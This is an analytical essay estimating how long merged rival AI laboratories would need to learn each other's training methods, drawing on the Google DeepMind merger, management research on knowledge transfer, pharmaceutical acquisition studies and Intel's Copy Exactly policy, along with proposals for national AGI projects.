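Researchers who found AI companies, or receive enormous offers to join them, are atypical. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) describes a recent example, a London start-up founded by David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, that raised $1.1 billion in its first large funding round. Four of Ineffable's six new co-founders had worked with Silver at DeepMind, three of them on AlphaStar, a system that played a video game at the highest level. Such a group already knows how to work together and has more money than most start-ups will ever raise. A merged company would also include less celebrated staff, who might learn a partner's methods more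 slowly.

Founders whose training runs fail may never release a model, so they don't appear in tables like the one above. This makes experienced teams look faster than they are on average. Founders also have to raise money, rent chips and write basic software, which makes their teams look slower than they are, but most of that delay would not apply to a merger.

Researchers also bring secrets with them, deliberately or not. xAI sued a former engineer in August 2025, accusing him of copying confidential files, and sued OpenAI a month later, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to get source code and knowledge of how xAI built data centres so quickly. OpenAI rejected the accusation. Lawsuits are poor evidence of what anyone took, but these show that xAI thinks departing staff can take operational experience with them as well as code. An outsider usually can't tell whether a recruit saved a new employer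 six months through good judgement or by remembering a confidential number.

Published work makes it even harder to tell how much experience speeds up a team, because a later team could be faster with less of it. Inkling's developers used Muon, a public optimizer, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that they trained it partly on data generated by open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. In 2021 Anthropic's founders had no such models to learn from and had to rely much more on what they remembered. But published work still leaves gaps. Raschka, an independent researcher who examined Inkling's architecture, could not judge the value of a small added component because Thinking Machines had published no ablation that tested it separately, whereas a new colleague at the company could ask about it.

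Meta's case is the closest of these to a merger of rivals, because its recruits came from several competing companies and had to agree on one way to train a model. They had a first model in ten months. But they rebuilt Meta's methods from scratch under a new leader and had little reason to defend the old system. In a merger, each team would arrive with a working system and colleagues who had spent years building it.

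## What studies of merged organisations show

Google Brain and DeepMind both had experienced staff and working systems when Google combined them in April 2023. DeepMind's Gopher and Google's PaLM had both outperformed GPT-3. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to keep from falling behind. The merger is the closest case so far to one between rival AI developers, although the two teams had unusual advantages. They had shared an owner since Google bought DeepMind in 2014, they could both use Google's chips, and each had published much of its work.

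The combined unit, Google DeepMind, announced its first joint model, Gemini 1.0, that December, less than eight months after the merger. Meta's rebuilt laboratory took ten months to produce its first model.

It is harder to say when the joint models caught up with the best rival. In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that Gemini models "are seen as leaders", according to Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*, but he had an interest in thinking so. Cai (2026) puts the date at November 2025, 31 months after the merger, when Gemini 3 briefly overtook its competitors. Cai's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, is based on interviews with seven people who knew about Gemini's development. The 31-month delay is a poor measure of how fast know-how passed between the teams, because OpenAI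 and Anthropic were also improving their models during that time.

Google gave Gemini two technical leads, Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain, and Oriol Vinyals from DeepMind. Public accounts are much less clear about how the teams divided the rest of the work or which methods each took from the other. In Google's *Building for our AI future*, Pichai wrote that joining the teams "helped accelerate our Gemini models", but nobody can check how quickly the teams would have progressed separately. The same note, published a year after the merger, announced that Google would move its remaining model-building teams into Google DeepMind. Google had also merged the groups that maintained its machine-learning software, partly to make decisions faster and allocate chips better.

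### What went wrong at Google

By the summer of 2026 Google had fallen behind again. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the company for giving coding too little priority. An employee who worked on model training gave a similar explanation in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), adding that Google had been busy defending its search business from ChatGPT. A company that had never gone through a merger could easily have made the same mistake.

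Other complaints do seem connected to the merger. Two of Cai's sources said that disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders and a shortage of computing capacity had left coding and other important areas with too few resources. Some leaders in London lost influence over Gemini after Koray Kavukcuoglu, who directed its development, moved to Google's headquarters in California in 2025. DeepMind staff told Nolan that they felt a constant "background pressure" for work to move there too. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting and said the company remained committed to London.

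In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Kavukcuoglu took over its daily operations. Dean and Vinyals, the merged unit's original technical leads, left in the same reshuffle to found a start-up, a little over three years after the merger. Their departure is only weak evidence that the merger failed, since rivals were offering large sums for senior researchers and some staff wanted shares in companies about to go public. Google has also since released Gemini 4 and again has one of the strongest public models.

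Nearly all these accounts come from anonymous employees at an unhappy time, who may blame a reorganisation for problems that had other causes. Still, the disagreements fit Nathan Lambert's account of training teams in Interconnects. He writes that a company can easily add people to collect data or build evaluations, but that it seems impossible to enlarge the group that makes the final decisions about architecture and data. Two merged developers would have two such groups. They could combine most of their other staff without choosing between leaders, but they would eventually have to decide who settles the design of the next model.

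Two mergers agreed in 2026 are too recent to judge. Cohere and Aleph Alpha, which both build language models for businesses, signed their agreement on 16 September but still needed regulators' approval (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). On 28 September, World Labs announced that it would join AMD, a chipmaker it had worked with since 2025, and that it expected to complete the deal by the end of the year (World Labs, 2026).

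### Why practices spread slowly inside companies

Management researchers have studied many more cases than AI offers, and have measured some of what journalists can only describe. *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) examined 122 attempts to move a practice from one part of a company to another, at companies including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. Each practice, such as a procedure for developing software, needed the coordinated work of many people. Such transfers can be valuable, since Szulanski often found that one unit performed twice as well as a comparable unit of the same company.

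For each transfer, Szulanski sent a questionnaire to the unit that already used the practice, the unit that was learning it, and a third party. He received 271 replies from eight companies. Respondents rated nine possible barriers and described how much trouble the transfer had caused, including delays, overspending and unmet expectations. He also asked about trouble at four stages: deciding on the transfer, preparing for it, making the practice work after the first day of use, and making it routine.

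He then used canonical correlation, a method that looks for the closest match between two sets of measurements:

R = corr(a₁x₁ + … + a₉x₉, b₁y₁ + … + b₅y₅)

The x's are the nine barriers and the y's are the five measures of trouble, all on a common scale. The method sets the weights a and b to maximise the correlation R, which was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. The weights on the barriers indicate how much each one contributed.

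| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Learners knew too little to absorb the practice | 0.53 |
| Nobody was sure why the practice worked | 0.34 |
| The two units had a distant or laborious relationship | 0.33 |
| Learners lacked motivation | 0.18 |
| The wider organisation gave little support | 0.10 |
| The practice had no record of success | 0.09 |
| Learners did not see the other unit as reliable | 0.09 |
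| The unit with the practice lacked motivation to share it | 0.05 |
| Learners were poor at making new practices routine | −0.25 |

Managers usually blame slow transfer on jealousy, poor incentives or a dislike of other people's ideas, but motivation mattered much less than the three barriers at the top of the table. Two leading AI teams should have little difficulty with the largest barrier, because each already knows how to train a frontier model. They would have much more trouble with uncertainty about causes. The relationship between the teams would depend heavily on what managers did.

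The negative weight at the bottom is surprising because it means learners who were better at making practices routine had more trouble. Szulanski's explanation is that they first had to give up their old routines. He collected his data four to eight months after each learning unit began using its new practice, when old habits may still have been strong. A team that has trained several good models in its own way would have more to unlearn than a new team.

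Szulanski's main analysis could use only 87 of the 271 replies, mostly because respondents had left out answers about delays and costs. A second analysis without those answers used 142 replies and found the same three leading barriers, but he warns that the sample may be too small for the other weights to be reliable. The study also missed most transfers that companies had abandoned. Respondents rated both the barriers and how difficult the transfer was, so someone who remembered a painful transfer may have rated everything poorly.

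The study may understate how much motivation matters when rivals merge, because Szulanski chose companies that had strong incentives to spread good practices and were already trying to do so. If nearly everyone is motivated, motivation can't explain much of the difference between transfers. Two teams that have spent years trying to beat each other, and whose leaders now want the same job, may be less willing to exchange what they know.

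### How transfer changes over the years

Szulanski's units already belonged to the same company. Bresman, Birkinshaw and Nobel (1999), in *Knowledge transfer in international acquisitions*, studied units that had recently changed owner, using a questionnaire and case studies of acquisitions by Swedish multinationals. They measured transfers of patents and technological know-how separately, so their results help separate explicit from tacit knowledge.

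Merged companies transferred patents more readily when the knowledge was easy to put into words, and they transferred more of them soon after the acquisition. They transferred know-how more readily when the two sides communicated often, visited each other and held meetings, and as time passed. A merged AI company would probably follow the same order, since it could copy code and experimental results in the first week but would have to build up the rest through joint work.

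The case studies also found that knowledge at first passed mostly from the acquirer, which imposed its own methods on the company it had bought. Later the two sides taught each other. Attitudes did not improve equally, and most people in the acquiring companies ended up with less respect for the acquired company than they had at the start. Bresman and colleagues suspect they had expected too much.

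This pattern suggests that in a merger of equals, the stronger partner, or the one whose executives are in charge, may discard something useful if it replaces the other's methods before learning what they were for. The three-day meeting in 1958 between American and British weapons designers avoided this, because each side described its weapons to the other and neither had the power to impose its design. A merged company could hold such a meeting before deciding whose software to keep.

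### What happens to inventors' output

Learning a partner's methods also takes time away from other work. Several studies have tried to measure this lost time in the pharmaceutical industry, where companies often merge and researchers leave a public record in their patents.

Paruchuri and colleagues (2006) followed 3,933 inventors whose companies had been bought. *Acquisition Integration and Productivity Losses in the Technical Core* reports that inventors generally became less productive when the buyer integrated their company into its own. Productivity fell most among those who had lost the most status and were no longer central to the organisation's work. In a merged AI company, these might be the people who built the training system that managers decided to drop and who best understood why it worked.

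A buyer could avoid the disruption by leaving the acquired company alone, but would then learn less from it. *Learning by being acquired* describes integration as having two conflicting effects. Shared procedures and goals help the buyer use what the acquired researchers know, but losing autonomy disrupts the researchers' routines and weakens their motivation.

*Acquisitions, inventors' turnover, and innovation* (Ornaghi and Cassi, 2026) measures the losses using European patent records for inventors at pharmaceutical companies between 1978 and 2015. It compares each inventor at an acquired company with one who had a similar career before the acquisition but whose company had no merger. An acquisition raised the proportion of inventors who stopped patenting by between 7.6 and 17.5 percentage points, and the proportion who moved to another employer by between 12.2 and 18.9 points. The best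 inventors were no less affected than the rest, so buyers can't have caused the losses simply by keeping the best researchers and letting weaker ones go.

Inventors who stayed also produced less. Ornaghi and Cassi's *Do pharmaceutical acquisitions undermine innovation by disrupting human capital* (2026), a shorter account of the research, reports that they had about 0.92 fewer patents than their counterparts after three years and 0.97 fewer after five, a reduction of roughly 11%. Most of the loss seems to have come in the first three years. An 11% reduction over three to five years equals four to seven months of an inventor's usual output.

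The loss was much smaller among inventors who worked with colleagues from the buyer. These inventors had been more productive even before the acquisition, so joint work may not be what prevented most of the damage. Managers may have picked the best people for joint work, or the best people may have found it for themselves. Joint work accounted for 57% of the patents produced after the acquisition by the inventors who stayed.

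The work of the buyer's own researchers is also cited less after an acquisition. *Acquiring Firm Inventors' Performance* covers 334 pharmaceutical acquisitions between 1990 and 2007 in which the buyer absorbed the other company. It measures how often later patents cited the work of 4,842 inventors, comparing each inventor up to seven years before and after the deal. The estimated effect is −0.061 on a logarithmic scale, or about 6% fewer citations.

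The study also compared inventors who had broad knowledge with specialists. The generalists' performance held up better when the two companies worked on very different technologies. When the companies' technologies were similar, as two AI developers' would be, the study found no reliable difference between the two groups. The study is therefore little help in choosing whom to send to learn a partner's methods.

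These percentages are a poor guide to the size of the effect in AI. Pharmaceutical companies often merge to save money, and some close laboratories afterwards. Glaxo, for instance, bought Wellcome in 1995 and shut its main British research centre, which had about 1,500 staff. An AI company that merged to build better models would have less reason to close laboratories. Patents also take years to appear, and a fall in patenting may partly reflect a decision to drop overlapping projects. But Ornaghi and Cassi cite two studies of American technology start-ups that found a similar pattern of departures. Staff who arrived through an acquisition left more often than people the buyers had hired in the usual way, and the difference was greater among senior and highly paid employees.

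Departures do more harm to a merged company's know-how than the fall in output does. A productive researcher who spends four months learning a partner's methods can make up the time later. But if the only person who remembers why a team abandoned a method leaves in the first year, the company may have to repeat an experiment to find out why.

### Intel's alternative to understanding

All these studies assume that learners need to understand the practice at least partly. Intel found a way to move a process between factories without this understanding. Its "Copy Exactly!" method required each new plant to reproduce every detail of a working one, including details nobody could justify.

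Craig Barrett, who ran Intel's manufacturing and later became its chairman, explained the origins of the method in Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009). In the mid-1980s Japanese companies were making chips better and more cheaply than Intel. Intel sent planeloads of staff to tour their factories, and after about two years concluded that the Japanese advantage came from applying ordinary engineering and statistical discipline very consistently, rather than from any important secrets. Intel trained its whole workforce in the same techniques and had improved dramatically by about 1990, when Japanese executives were regularly visiting Intel to see how it was done. Intel took roughly five years to learn openly visible methods from its rivals, though it had to retrain an entire company and could not hire the Japanese engineers as a group, as a merger would allow.

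Intel had about six large plants that were supposed to use the same technology, but each manager had chosen different equipment and recipes, so moving a product from one plant to another was still "next to impossible". Barrett called a meeting of 21 senior manufacturing executives and told them that all the plants would become identical. When one asked for a vote, Barrett agreed but said that he had 22 votes. The plants ended up with the same equipment, recipes, air conditioning and even paint.

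The paint probably had no effect on the chips, but checking whether each detail mattered would have taken far longer than copying them all. An engineer who guessed wrong could also lose months of production. The laser builders who copied a working laser's metal frame had benefited in the same way.

*Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* (Gasser, 1998) reports results from inside Intel. Engineers' uncontrolled changes had limited output when the company introduced an earlier generation of chips. Gasser found that copying the development plant's methods increased output in three later generations. Intel was also improving in other ways over those years, so copying may not explain the whole increase, and Gasser was evaluating his own employer's policy. Intel applied the policy to its suppliers too. According to WikiChip, suppliers could not change a part once Intel had approved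 the specification, and each approved process had to pass a yearly audit.

Copying exactly is far cheaper for an AI developer than it was for Intel. The developer needs the partner's code and settings, the same data in the same order, the same versions of all supporting software and the same type of chip. Engineers could test the copy by repeating one of the partner's small experiments and comparing the loss curves. A test the size of SmolLM3's standard ablation would need very little equipment. If the curves matched, the team would know it had missed nothing that mattered at that scale. It could then change one setting at a time to find out which ones matter.

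This would be the quickest way for a merged company to start using a partner's methods, possibly within days, and it would work even if the partner did not know which details mattered. It would also carry over the partner's mistakes, such as SmolLM3's seed bug, and the small experiment would not reveal them because the copy and the original would have the same fault.

A larger problem is that Intel made millions of copies of the same chip, whereas AI developers rarely want to train the same model twice. The next model will usually be larger or have a different design, so some of the copied settings will be wrong. Short tests may not show which ones, as the Argonne team found with its optimizers, and engineers who had copied the settings without understanding them would not know which to adjust.

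Copying works even less well on different hardware, as DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei's chips suggests. A company that uses Google's TPUs would have to rewrite parts of the software its partner had written for Nvidia's GPUs. It would then have to decide which details to preserve, a decision that exact copying was meant to avoid.

Barrett also admitted that the method "drives a lot of our people nuts", because engineers want to adjust a process to suit their own plant. He could overrule plant managers, who couldn't run an Intel factory anywhere else. Senior AI researchers can easily find another employer, and Paruchuri and colleagues' results suggest that those who stay may do worse if they lose status. A merged company would probably do better to copy exactly for a first small model and leave each team's own system running, so that nobody has to give up a working method before the copy is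 known to work.

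## Estimating how long merged rival teams would need

After a merger, one team could repeat the other's small experiments within days, but it would take longer to learn why the methods work and how to change them. The delay depends on how each kind of know-how passes between teams. The times in this table are guesses based on the cases described so far.

| Know-how | How it passes | What sets the pace | Likely time |
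|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and settings | Staff get access to the files | Permissions and compatible chips | Days |
| Results of past experiments, including failures | People or AI agents search the records, and someone explains them | Finding the right experiments and the people who remember them | Weeks |
| Skill at finding faults | Engineers from both teams work on the same run | How often instructive faults occur | One to three months |
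| Judgement about what to try at a larger scale | Both teams plan a model, train it and see how it turns out | The length of a training cycle | One or two cycles |

A training cycle is the time from planning one major model to learning from its results. Extra staff or agents could search old records faster, but they would still have to wait for faults to happen before diagnosing them, and for the run to end before judging the finished model. If a run has one instructive fault a week, an engineer who joins it for three months will see about a dozen.

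### How long the teaching would take

Suppose 300 people each need 60 hours of teaching, and 40 experts can each teach for eight hours a week. These numbers are invented, and readers can put their own into the formula:

weeks = L × H × (1 − A) / (E × W × G)

- L is the number of learners (300).
- H is the hours of teaching each learner needs (60).
- A is the share of questions that AI agents answer instead of experts.
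- E is the number of experts (40).
- W is the hours each expert teaches per week (8).
- G is the number of learners in each session.

The learners need 18,000 hours in total, and the experts can supply 320 a week, so one-to-one teaching would take about 56 weeks. Teaching in groups of four would reduce that to 14 weeks, or to seven if agents also answered half the questions.

The limit of eight hours, a fifth of a normal working week, matters because experts can easily lose far more time. Enquiries halted the development work of the laser's inventors for a year. If each team in a merger had 300 learners and 40 experts, both teams could teach at once and still finish in 14 weeks, but each expert would also need time to learn from the other team.

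The two shorter estimates rest on generous assumptions. One is that an hour in a group of four teaches each person as much as an hour alone with the expert. If it taught half as much, each learner would need 120 hours and the 14 weeks would become 28. If it taught a quarter as much, teaching in groups would save no time.

The other assumption is that agents would save half of the experts' time by answering half the questions. But agents would probably answer the easy questions, which take experts the least time. If those questions took up only a fifth of the teaching, agents would cut 14 weeks to 11 instead of seven. OpenAI's figures for its agents don't help much here, because completing a task is different from explaining why a team stopped using a method.

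The company couldn't quickly enlarge the group of 40 by asking new learners to teach others. In Collins's laser study, people who knew every detail of the laser but had never built one could not pass on the skill. Learners would probably need to work through a training run before they could teach.

### Adding the training cycles

Suppose a cycle takes three months, or 13 weeks. If the company finished all the teaching in groups of four before starting a shared cycle, the total would be 27 weeks with one cycle and 40 with two. If people learned during the cycles instead, the total would be whichever took longer, the teaching or the cycles, which is 14 weeks with one cycle and 26 with two.

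Assuming complete overlap is optimistic because experts have the least time to teach when a run is in trouble, although that is also when a learner can get the most from watching them.

The next table starts from the 26-week case, which assumes groups of four, no help from agents and two cycles. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the rest the same.

| Assumption | Starting value | Values tried | Total weeks |
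|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a cycle | 3 months | 2 to 6 months | 17 to 52 |
| Learners in each session | 4 | 8 down to 1 | 26 to 56 |
| Number of cycles | 2 | 1 to 3 | 14 to 39 |
| Hours each learner needs | 60 | 20 to 200 | 26 to 47 |
| Number of experts | 40 | 60 down to 20 | 26 to 28 |
| Hours each expert teaches per week | 8 | 16 down to 4 | 26 to 28 |
| Share of questions agents answer | None | None to 80% | 26 |

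The estimate depends most on the length of a cycle, and three months may be too short for the largest models. OpenAI spent about a year preparing GPT-4.5 before training began. A merged company could shorten the cycle by training a smaller model first, but its staff would then learn less about faults that appear only at full scale.

In this example, agents that only answer questions would not shorten the total time, because the cycles take longer than the teaching, but they would free experts for other work. Agents that also ran experiments and monitored training might save calendar time by shortening each cycle.

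### Three goals

The quickest goal to reach is running the other team's recipe unchanged. If both teams used the same type of chips, the merged team could probably reproduce a small model in one to four weeks. Reproducing a full-size model would take that long plus the length of the training run. If the teams used different chips, engineers might need many months to adapt the software.

Combining the best parts of both recipes takes longer because the parts may not work together. If the recipes differ in ten choices with two options each, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. Testing each change separately takes only ten experiments, but it would miss methods that work well alone and badly together. There are 45 pairs to check, though engineers who know why each team made its choices could rule out many of them in advance. Four to six months is a reasonable guess for the total,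 including a few weeks for this work, one shared cycle and some delays.

The merged teams would probably need two cycles, or six to twelve months, to train a stronger successor together. In the first cycle they would find out whose predictions to trust, and in the second they would use what they learned at a larger scale. This guess is at least plausible, since Google's merged unit and Meta's rebuilt laboratory each had a first model within a year. But a team can finish a joint model before its members have learned most of what they could from each other.

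Both teams would also have improved their models if they had stayed apart. Suppose the merged company loses three months of progress and then improves its models 25% faster than the better team would have alone. It gains a quarter of a month each month, so it needs another 12 months to make up the loss. If it is 50% faster, it needs six.

### Reluctance, departures and compartments

If the experts gave four hours a week instead of eight, teaching in groups of four would take 28 weeks. Reluctance would probably slow teaching more than this estimate shows, because an expert can attend every session and volunteer nothing, as some of the laser builders did with visitors.

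Reluctance seems more likely if a government arranges the merger. In *IV. The Project*, part of an essay series about the race to advanced AI, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the leading American laboratories will "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge under the government. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the incentives that might persuade companies to join such a project as an open research question. Even if a company agrees to join, its best researchers may look for other jobs. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, acknowledges that top American researchers might not want to work for a government project. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) Forethought thinks that involving several countries would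 help with recruitment and make researchers more willing to put up with strict security.

Departures would lengthen the teaching only a little, from 14 weeks to about 18 if a fifth of the 40 experts left before it began. The greater danger is that some knowledge would be lost. If each expert has a 20% chance of leaving, something that only one expert knows has a 20% chance of being lost, compared with 4% if two experts know it and less than 1% if three do. This assumes that experts decide independently, which is doubtful because close colleagues often leave together to found a company. Even so, the first weeks of teaching should probably go to whatever only one expert knows.

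A national project would probably also have stricter security than a company. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests it may be the most secure kind of project, because a government can impose strict standards on staff, buildings and networks. Secret work is often divided into compartments, and people in one can't discuss it with people in another. Suppose a project divides the 300 learners equally between three compartments, which have 24, 12 and four experts. In groups of four, teaching would take about eight weeks in the first compartment, 16 in the second and 47 in the third. The same 40 experts could finish in 14 weeks if they were allowed to teach across compartments.

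*Total research transparency would be nice*, a post by a researcher at METR, describes problems that compartments caused in practice. METR was preparing a report on the risk that AI companies lose control of their models, and for months only a very small group there could see and discuss everything the companies had disclosed. When the group could finally consult more people, those people raised many considerations it had missed. In a separate exercise, one employee spent three weeks hiding the state of the work from a manager. In a training project, the same rules could prevent an engineer who hits a puzzling fault from finding the colleague who had seen it before.

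Security would interfere less if both teams worked inside the same boundary. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes one such arrangement, in which nearly all researchers and their chips are inside a guarded site and outsiders see only approved reports. Colleagues there could question each other freely unless the project also restricted what groups inside the site could share.

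### Methods that change during the teaching

Experts keep inventing things while they teach, so learners have a moving target. If new methods add N hours of material per learner each week, and each learner receives C hours of teaching a week, the time needed becomes:

weeks = H / (C − N)

In groups of four, each learner receives about 4.3 hours of teaching a week (C). If new material takes one hour a week (N), catching up takes 18 weeks instead of 14. One to one, each learner receives only about 1.07 hours a week, and nearly all of it goes on new material, so catching up would take 900 weeks, or more than 17 years. Slow teaching may therefore never finish, even if every expert is willing to help.

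The company can avoid much of this by having both teams develop new methods together from the start, so nobody has to teach them later. It can also skip teaching old methods that it plans to replace, but that saves time only if the experts can tell which lessons will still matter for the next model. The habit of investigating small unexplained faults, for example, will probably remain useful even if a particular learning rate soon becomes useless.

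### What proposals for a single project expect

Supporters of a single project often expect it to be faster than separate companies. The forum post *Should we nationalize AI development* argues that one agency should hire the companies' researchers and that merging the companies would improve their capabilities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that centralisation could speed up an American project and extend its lead.

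Part of the expected gain comes from extra computing power, which takes little learning to use. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, officials plan to take trailing companies' data centres and give them to the leading company if America's lead is threatened. This would raise the leading company's share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. Its engineers would have to make their software work on unfamiliar clusters, but they wouldn't have to learn the other companies' methods.

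The teams would also gain from pooling their ideas. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives very rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would reach outsiders under different rules: 67% if nearly all research were public, 47% if researchers worked inside a secure site but could come and go, and 14% if they could not leave or send information out. The missing third in the most open case is not an estimate of tacit knowledge, because the plan would still keep some training data secret, and a merged partner would have that data. The 47% guess is more relevant because the AI Futures Project expects people leaving the site to be the main source of leaks and thinks researchers can often memorise algorithms. If so, two merged teams could exchange many of their best ideas in conversation within weeks, before they knew how to use all of them.

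In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought is less sure that a single project would be faster. Pooled computing power would speed up the work, but more bureaucracy and less innovation would slow it, and Forethought couldn't tell which effect would be larger. The paper gives no figure for how long the teams would take to learn from each other. Forethought also points out that teams inside one project might still race each other. That would preserve some of the motivation to work quickly but also give people a reason to hold back what they know.

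A model by the economist Li Gan gives some idea of how much the loss of a rival could matter. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that three competing laboratories, each using half its computing power to develop more capable models, get through this period in 18 months. A common rule that maximised the laboratories' joint payoff would stretch it to 69. With only two laboratories, each has less to gain from speed and uses 11% of its computing power for this research. For a share x, Gan's formula gives the time T in months:

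2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50% / x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

At 11%, T is between 27 and 28 months. Suppose there are two laboratories because two of the original three merged. If the merged one has twice as much computing power and still uses 11% for research, that counts as 22% in the formula, and T is about 23 months. In this example, losing a rival adds more time than pooling the chips saves.

The comparison is only rough, because a laboratory with twice the computing power might choose a different share. The laboratories in Gan's model also slow down deliberately, because going at full speed in the model carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Managers who thought the risk was much smaller might slow down less. The 23 months therefore don't indicate how quickly people would learn from each other, but they show why two merged teams could learn each other's methods easily and still release their next model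 later than they would have separately.

International projects would face further delays before any teaching began. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that a global project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination between governments. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) gives a more optimistic forecast for a project without the United States and China. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in other countries, and argues that such a project could produce frontier models within the next few years. Much of that time would presumably be spent buying chips and persuading researchers to move, which two established companies have already done.

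A government could also choose a project design that needs less merging of teams. Forethought's 2026 proposal would have an international project hire one or more existing companies to develop the AI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as otherwise. If the project hired only one company, that company's team could stay together but would learn nothing from the rivals left out. The earlier Forethought note mentions a central project that does only pretraining and safety testing, while several companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Each company could then keep its own post-training team, and only the pretraining and safety-testing staff would have to learn each other's methods.
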